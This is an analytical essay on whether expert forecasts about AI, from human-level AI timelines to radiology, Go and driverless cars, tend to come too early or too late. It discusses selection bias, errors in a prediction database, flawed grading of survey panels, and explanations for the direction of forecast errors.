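Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is famous because hospitals went on hiring them. If software had taken over their work by 2021, people would now be quoting the radiologists who had said their jobs were safe. A sceptic can make a similar argument about every well-known case. Writers look for experts who were badly wrong, so the forecasts they preserve can't show how often experts are wrong. Those forecasts also can't show whether experts tend to predict change too early or too late, because the outcome determines which of those errors there are to find.

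Suppose twenty experts forecast when machine learning will overtake an established method, and each names a different year, from one to twenty years ahead. If it happens after four years, sixteen forecasts were too late, and newspapers will quote the expert who said twenty. If it still hasn't happened after twenty-one years, all twenty forecasts were too early, and newspapers will quote the expert who said one. The experts made the same forecasts in both cases. On this argument, Go, radiology and driverless cars are only three observations, however many quotations survive about each. Brundage made a narrower version of this objection when he complained about cherry-picked opinions on Go.

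### A database of AI predictions

One way to answer the sceptic is to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled the database by searching the literature systematically.

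Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the year by which the forecaster put the chance of AI at 50%, if the forecaster gave one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he notes that the list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

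The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more, but about a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast (21 of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts and non-experts were probably guessing in much the same way. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

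The database could not have shown whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so all 15 forecasts whose dates had passed were too early, and no forecast could yet be graded too late.

### What the re-analysis changed

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight options. Five people, including Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again.

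| Forecasters | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. Armstrong still sees a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among those trying to build AGI.

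Grace's project also cleaned the database, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. The project removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's forecast, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing forecasts, which left 65. Age and predicted wait were practically uncorrelated (−0.017). If people tended to expect AI near the end of their lives, older forecasters would have predicted shorter waits, so the original finding about death dates still holds.

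Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 expired forecasts looked much like all the others, and inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that thirty people made forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and that each time ten people said ten years, ten said twenty and ten said thirty. By the end of 2010, sixty of the ninety forecasts have expired. Half of those were for ten years ahead, compared with a third of all ninety. So expired forecasts should look shorter than the rest if people's forecasting habits stay the same, and if they look alike, those habits have probably changed.

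### Which forecasts get written down

Even a systematic search finds only what people chose to publish. AI Impacts argues that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and will find a publisher more easily. Suppose ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the other five probably won't, so a researcher will record only the five early predictions.

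The original database contained errors of this kind. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. The database recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but omitted Kapor's. Because Kurzweil's prediction can only err by being too early and Kapor's by being too late, the omission removed a possible "too late" error.

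Surveys avoid much of this problem because they also reach people with nothing exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates tended to be later, by very roughly a decade or less.

Memorable statements can be a misleading guide to what most researchers expected. The database's six forecasts from before 1980 all expected human-level AI within thirty years, which fits the usual story that early AI researchers were wildly overconfident. But when Donald Michie, one of the researchers who bet against Levy on chess, surveyed more than sixty people in AI and computer science in the 1970s, their median answer was fifty years. That median is imprecise because the survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, but his respondents as a group don't seem to have been any more optimistic than those in modern surveys.

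This bias favours forecasts that prove too early, so it can't explain the forecasts about Go that proved too late. Those became known mostly because people looked for them, or admitted making them, after AlphaGo won.

### Forecasts of military technology

General studies of technology forecasting provide another check, since their authors did not set out to collect mistakes about AI. Kott and Perconti searched for publications from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They extracted 81 specific statements about ground warfare from five sources, one of them a novel, including a prediction that armies would use robotic vehicles as scouts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each statement. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to the most knowledgeable scorers.

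The average score was 0.76. It isn't directly comparable with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, because the two studies counted success differently. If a 1995 forecast said a device would exist in 2020 and it went on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it missed by 15 years, and their margin for this forecast would be seven and a half.

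Kott and Perconti's method therefore finds forecasts that were too early but misses nearly all that were too late, because only a few statements said that a technology would not exist by 2020 and so could prove too late. They also left out technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. They found that these writers were usually right that a technology would exist by 2020. That is useful to an army planning its research, but it doesn't show whether the writers tended to expect technologies too soon or too late.

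### The problem of grading too soon

Kott and Perconti published their grades in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due, so some of the forecasts they marked as failures may have come true on time. Early grading distorts a survey of median dates more seriously. If 32 forecasts are well calibrated, about 16 of the events will happen before their forecast dates, and those forecasts are the first that anyone can grade. A grader who checks after one year might find two events that happened earlier than forecast and none that happened later, and wrongly conclude that the panel was too cautious.

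Alexander's count of nine to zero against the 2022 panel is much weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the panel's dates had yet passed.

One solution is to grade only forecasts that have come due. Only six of the 32 come due by the end of 2026. Four of the six events happened before their forecast dates: sorting unfamiliar objects, writing simple Python programs, answering factual questions and writing a school essay. The other two, beating the best players of Angry Birds and StarCraft, had not happened by June 2023. If they still haven't, four forecasts were too late and two too early. Sixteen more come due in 2027, so a fair test of this panel should be possible soon.

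Another solution is to use the dates by which the panel gave each milestone a 10% chance of happening. If the panel were well calibrated, about one milestone in ten would happen before its 10% date, or about three of the 32. The expected number by June 2023 was lower, because many of the 10% dates were probably still in the future. Alexander reports that eight milestones happened before their 10% dates. If the panel were well calibrated and the milestones were independent, eight or more would do so only about 1% of the time. His printed tables for 2022 give only the medians, so readers can't use them to check the count of eight.

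The result also depends on including three milestones that AI had reached before the survey began. The panel's errors on those were about what AI could already do, rather than what it would do later. Without them, five or six of the remaining 29 milestones were reached before their 10% dates, when at most about three would be expected from a well-calibrated panel. Chance alone would produce five or more about 16% of the time, and six or more about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence of bias, even assuming the milestones were independent.

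The early milestones weren't independent, because ChatGPT accounted for five of the six that were still open when the survey closed. *Language models surprised us* attributes the sixth, the school essay, to ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4. If five events each have a 10% chance of coming early, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if a single advance brings them all.

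### Counting what should have happened by now

Graders can avoid this problem by comparing the number of events a panel expected by a given date with the number that occurred. In early 2023, Levermore did this for the 2016 survey. He added up rough probabilities for all 32 milestones and estimated that the panel had expected about nine to happen by then. He judged that ten had.

Levermore also tested whether earlier or later dates would have been more accurate. The panel's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. By this measure, the 2016 panel's forecasts were not clearly too early or too late. The test is crude, because Levermore used only the 10%, 50% and 90% points and rounded each forecast down to the nearest of these.

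### When both sides can claim success

Levermore's result also depends on what he counted as an achievement. The panel expected AI to advance faster than it did if the true number of achievements was seven, the low end of his range, but more slowly than it did if the number was fifteen, the high end. A grader who already believed that forecasts tend to be too early, or too late, could therefore find that pattern by deciding each doubtful case in its favour.

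It was unclear whether AI had met the milestone of explaining its own moves in a computer game. A reader who commented on Levermore's grading had played part of a chess game with ChatGPT, which explained every move but then began making illegal ones. Forecasters who had predicted success by 2022 or in 2030 could both cite this game as support, the first for its explanations and the second for its illegal moves. The dispute over whether Waymo fulfilled Brooks's taxi prediction is similar.

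"Human-level AI" is even vaguer. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* quotes two researchers who answered the same question about it. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. Researchers using these two definitions could both forecast 2050 and be predicting different events.

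### What survives

These corrections remove the surveys' most one-sided result, nine late forecasts and no early ones. They also cast doubt on the claim that early AI researchers as a group expected quick success, and they weaken some of the evidence from the expert panel that began in 2025, because a benchmark forecast checked before its date can be shown to be too late but not too early.

The 2022 tournament is less vulnerable to selective memory and uneven grading, because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and graded the AI benchmark forecasts on fixed dates. Early grading therefore can't explain why participants' forecasts of the benchmark scores were too low.

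The difference between kinds of task is better supported than any overall tendency to be too early or too late. On a fixed list of questions, the 2016 panel was mostly too early about games and robotics and mostly too late about language and programming. Kott and Perconti found a related difference in military forecasts, which scored an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. They also describe a study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

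## Why would experts misjudge the date, and in which direction?

Most explanations of these errors account for only one direction. For example, forecasters who overlook a coming jump in funding will predict a date that is too late, and those who mistake one task for a whole job will predict one that is too early. Each explanation fits some cases but not others, and several turn out to explain both early and late predictions.

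### A jump in effort

Brundage thought that people who predicted too late a date for Go had projected the progress of small teams. A trend in past results depends on the money, data and hardware that past projects had, so if a much larger company takes up the problem, the event will come earlier than the trend implies. David Levy admitted to this mistake about Go. Weather forecasting is probably another example, since two of the learned models that surprised specialists came from Google DeepMind and Huawei.

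Not knowing how much effort was going into the work doesn't explain the predictions about driverless cars, because the executives who promised them knew how much their companies were spending and were still too early. A change in effort can cause an error in either direction, since effort can fall as well as rise. American funding for machine translation largely ended after 1966, and General Motors closed Cruise, so anyone who had assumed that the work would continue was likely to be too early.

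### Over-correcting for earlier failures

Forecasters who have watched other people's predictions fail may add too many years to their own, as Ken Thompson perhaps did with chess. AI researchers had many such failures to learn from. Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s, and he believed they were doing so again. In 1979, while discussing chess computers, Douglas Hofstadter joked that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Anyone who applied that law literally would keep moving the predicted date later.

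The only evidence for this explanation is a few people's recollections. The researchers surveyed in 2016 presumably knew their field's history, yet their errors were split about evenly between too early and too late. By Levermore's test, they would also have been less accurate if they had predicted later dates.

### Judging difficulty by what people find hard

Strong Go players can't fully explain their judgement, so Levy concluded that programmers would struggle to program it into a machine. People may assume that a task is as hard for a machine as it is for them. Their predicted dates would then be too late for intellectual work and too early for things that most people do without effort.

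Experts may judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people, which would make their dates too early for easy tasks and too late for hard ones. This explanation fits the 2016 survey better than the others do, since the panel expected AI to fold laundry by 2021 but to prove publishable theorems only in 2066. It fits some famous cases badly. Herbert Simon's prediction about chess was 30 years too early, even though chess is hard for people. Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine a computer turning left across traffic, although most adults learn to drive.

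Brooks describes a related mistake that makes forecasts too early. People who hear that a machine has performed a task tend to credit it with the wider competence a person would need to do the same. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer either question.

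Chatbots now easily answer the kind of questions Brooks used as examples. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student could after a month of classes, and he took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving its own programs. Less than nine years later, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic. Brooks gave no date, so we can't calculate how early or late he was, but he seems to have underestimated what learned systems would be able to do, though he was right to warn that companies would adopt them slowly.

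### Taking a task for a job

Gans argues that Hinton was wrong about radiologists because a job consists of many decisions, and prediction is only one part of each. Forecasters who assume that software will replace a job once it can make the prediction will expect the change too early. The mistake is easy to make. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, and neither of the two eminent researchers on stage objected. He and his co-authors became more cautious only after studying what radiologists do.

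Benchmarks may lead experts to predict the date too early. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work, so people who judge AI by benchmarks will overestimate its practical effects. The experts in METR's 2025 trial seem to have made a similar mistake.

Some jobs consist largely of one repeated task. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Her account of radiology may also understate the risk to some radiologists. It cites a 2012 study of staff at three hospitals, which found that radiologists spend about a third of their time on images. One reader replied that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

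### Taking a demonstration for a service

Brooks (2018) wrote in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. His main example is self-driving cars, which by 2017 were already three decades past their first demonstrations on public roads.

Rare situations explain much of the delay for cars, and they also cause problems for medical software. Developers usually train it on clear images with an agreed diagnosis and leave out blurred, dark or oddly angled scans. Of the radiology models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about software that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

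Doctors may also behave differently once they have the software. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clear. A forecaster who knew only how accurate the software and the doctors were separately would have expected them to do better together.

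### Licensing, liability and payment

A system that works as a service may still need permission to operate, and someone has to insure it and pay for it. Forecasters who ignore these requirements are likely to predict deployment and displacement too early.

The US Food and Drug Administration sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor. Developers of assistive tools have to show that their software performs as well as tools already on sale, while developers of autonomous tools must also show that their software will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't read reliably. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

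Developers can overcome these obstacles for a narrow product. IDx-DR is allowed to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a physician. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and refers them to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker compensates clinics for damages caused by its errors if they followed the instructions.

Payment can delay or speed up a technology's adoption. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu point out that where insurers pay hospitals for each procedure, AI that makes procedures unnecessary can cost a hospital money. But an extra payment of about $7 a mammogram helped the early mammogram software to spread. By 2010 American radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms, although it hadn't made their readings more accurate. Anyone who had judged the software on its merits would have expected much slower adoption.

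The explanation that licensing, regulators and insurers delay adoption fits programming, where workers need no licence and AI took over much of the typing within about a year at some companies. It fits weather forecasting less well, because the European weather centre still runs its physics-based model even though no regulator or insurer prevents it from switching.

### Cheaper work can mean more work

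A forecaster who predicts that employers will need fewer workers because a system makes each one more productive is assuming that the amount of work will stay the same.

Radiology already went through one such change in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' output rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. For patients sent home from emergency departments, digital systems cut the typical wait for an X-ray report from 76 hours to 38. Doctors then ordered more scans, and American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

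Suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists, and each becomes able to handle 27% more scans. If the number of scans stays the same, the group needs only 79 radiologists (100 ÷ 1.27), and a forecaster might predict 21 job losses. If the number of scans rises by 60%, the group needs 126 (160 ÷ 1.27) and has to recruit. With the larger gain of 98%, it would need 51 radiologists for the original number of scans and 81 for the higher number.

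| Rise in scans per radiologist | Radiologists needed for the same number of scans | Radiologists needed for 60% more scans |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 79 | 126 |
| 98% | 51 | 81 |

Employment grows only if demand rises by a larger percentage than output per worker. Forecasters who ignore demand will therefore predict job losses too early, or predict losses that never come. But rising demand can't offset every productivity gain. The example is simplified, because it combines one Canadian hospital's productivity with American demand, and faster scanners contributed to both. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the change from film.

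### Money and reputation

People who need investors, research grants or recruits have a reason to name an early date. Brooks, for example, recalls that when he ran MIT's AI laboratory, he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups. To show sponsors how fast technology was changing, he used the storage of a $400 iPod, which had doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. He projected this growth a few years ahead and asked what people would do with so much memory in their pockets. Yearly doubling would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's whole music collection.

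The executives who promised driverless cars had similar incentives, and all their dates in the earlier table were too early. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the outside experts in the METR trial earned more for accuracy and still expected too much of AI. Heads of AI companies also have a strong commercial interest in optimism, yet by Todd's account they forecast AI's recent progress more accurately than most experts. People defending a profession have the opposite incentive, to predict later dates.

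### Is capability forecast too late and displacement too early?

The explanations for late forecasts mostly concern what a system can do, while those for early forecasts mostly concern what happens once it can do it. This suggests the hypothesis that experts tend to predict that capabilities will arrive later, and displacement sooner, than they actually do.

One reason for misjudged dates, according to Brooks, is that people assume new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change throughout the economy all move at the same speed. A company can update a website every hour, but many cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040. Factories still run on a type of controller that dates from 1968, and one large manufacturer of such equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Even Brooks found these differences in speed hard to allow for.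 Many readers thought his 2018 predictions very pessimistic, but in 2026 he concluded that they had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. In slides of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as a language model, and companies then use it to build products, such as a code editor. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in the first doesn't remove the delays in the others.

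Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that making a product available doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving field.

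The record of the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo supports the distinction. In 2021 he wrote an essay describing what he expected of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is hard to test because they expect slow effects whether or not capability advances quickly. When Kokotajlo's colleagues asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. But they also made two forecasts about capability that may prove wrong. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup. One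 contest on mixed subjects doesn't refute their claim about forecasting, but if AI keeps winning, they will have been too cautious about capability, which is the error the hypothesis predicts for their side.

### Amara's law

An older rule of thumb links the direction of the error to the length of the forecast. Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future in California, observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that the occasion is unclear and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea is older in any case, since in 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted what he called a modern maxim, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and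 underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) says technologists make both errors because they look at the technology and not at the economy around it. At first they overlook obstacles such as purchasing rules, training and established routines. Later they overlook what thousands of firms will build once those obstacles are gone. After MP3 files made it possible to send music over the internet, the industry spent years in legal battles before subscriptions and streaming changed how people buy and listen to music. Brooks gives the example of GPS, which the American military designed for aiming bombs and nearly cancelled several times, but which now helps synchronise electricity grids.

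Amara's law concerns the size of an effect rather than its date, and it doesn't specify where the short run ends. Licklider's version does specify this, but the record doesn't fit it well. Hinton looked five to ten years ahead and expected too much. AI Digest's respondents looked one year ahead and expected about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. Some very long forecasts about Go and mathematics were too late, which fits the law, but so was Coulom's ten-year forecast, made less than two years before the event.

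### What doesn't fit

AI companies' revenue is a problem for the hypothesis. Revenue measures deployment, which should have lagged behind forecasts if the hypothesis is right. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thought the 2025 results largely supported him, except that revenue grew faster than either group had expected.

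Forecasts of what machines could do, rather than whose jobs they would take, have also been too early. The 2016 survey's forecasts for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds were of this kind, as were Hinton's claim that software would soon read scans better than radiologists and Musk's promise that Tesla's cars would drive themselves.

Forecasts of displacement look too early partly because of when they were judged. AI has not yet displaced radiologists or taxi drivers, so no forecast that it would can have been too late. The forecasting panel that began in 2025 mostly expected no large effect on employment by now, and there hasn't been one, whereas the early forecasts of displacement came from people who chose to announce it.

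The best-known cases, Go and radiology, also differ in that Go is a game with a score and radiology is a profession. Forecasts about professions may tend to be too early for some other reason, such as the harm a mistake can do. That could produce the same contrast between Go and radiology even if the difference between capability and displacement didn't matter.

| Established method | Forecasts of capability | Forecasts of displacement |
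|---|---|---|
| A game, a program or a measured task | Mostly too late for Go, weather and mathematics, too early for StarCraft and laundry | None with a date |
| A profession | Too early for reading scans and driving anywhere | Too early for radiologists and taxi drivers |

Both forecasts about professions in the bottom row were too early, whether they concerned capability or displacement. So the kind of established method predicts the direction of the error about as well as the kind of event does. A dated forecast of when a weather centre will switch off its physics-based model would help separate the two, because it would concern the displacement of a program rather than a profession.

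Even if the hypothesis describes the past, it may not continue to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. If capability advances far enough, a forecaster who routinely adds ten years to predictions about jobs could give dates that are much too late.

### Does the kind of expert matter?

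Machine-learning researchers have erred in both directions. As a group, they were evenly split between too early and too late in 2016, and were too late in 2022. Hinton, one of the most eminent, was too early about radiologists. Gans thinks that scientists often draw conclusions about what society should do from what they know about the technology. If he is right, their forecasts should be less reliable about workplace use than about test performance.

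Practitioners know the workplace better than outsiders do. Langlotz was right that radiologists would keep their jobs, though he also had an interest in defending his profession. But practical knowledge didn't stop the programmers in METR's trial from believing that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Their forecast of its effect was still closer than those of the machine-learning experts and economists, who had never worked on the code.

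Executives have the clearest tendency to predict too early, at least about cars. AI executives have a better record, perhaps because they were often forecasting what their own laboratories would do next. Amodei's prediction about code may have come true on time at Anthropic, but not for programming in general.

In the 2022 tournament, trained forecasters were even further off than specialists about AI benchmarks, but more accurate than them about climate technology. Their skill at estimating probabilities didn't make up for underestimating how fast AI was progressing. The same tendency to expect slow progress could be an advantage on questions about jobs, where less has changed.

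These comparisons are rough because the groups mostly answered different questions. Members of the panel that began in 2025 all answer the same questions, but many of their predictions can't be checked for years. For now, the differences within each group look at least as large as those between groups.

Two experts can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what follows from them. According to Epoch AI, this is how Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, differs from Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Erdil thinks benchmark scores reveal less about progress towards AGI than Lifland thinks they do, so comparing their benchmark forecasts would miss much of their disagreement.

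### What the accurate forecasters did

Several of the most accurate forecasters measured the past rate of improvement and extrapolated from it. Yamashita did this for Go, and Hsu did something similar with the speed of chips. Neither needed to know how the winning program would work, and Hsu was wrong about that. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big idea in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper had already appeared. Language models became that idea in 2023, and their key paper was published in 2017. Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year.

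Extrapolating what looks like exponential growth is risky. Brooks points out that the growth may reach a physical limit, that it may stop once customers have all they want, or that it may never have been exponential. The last is a danger when a forecaster has only a few data points. Brooks had five for the iPod's storage, all exactly on the curve, and they would have misled anyone who didn't ask why people were buying more of it.

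The better forecasters of jobs and services looked at the details of the work. Gans and his co-authors listed what people would still have to do with medical images. Gill Pratt of Toyota distinguished self-driving cars that work in particular places from those that work anywhere, and gave a date only for the first. Templeton also named a place, and his date is likely to be wrong by about a year.

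These people are easier to find because they turned out to be right, so their methods may look better than they are. Someone who extended a different line in 2011, or listed the tasks of a different profession, may have been wrong and forgotten. Brooks at least records that at the end of 2017, when a bitcoin cost about $14,000, he almost predicted the year in which it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because the current price already made no sense to him, so he had no basis for predicting a future one.
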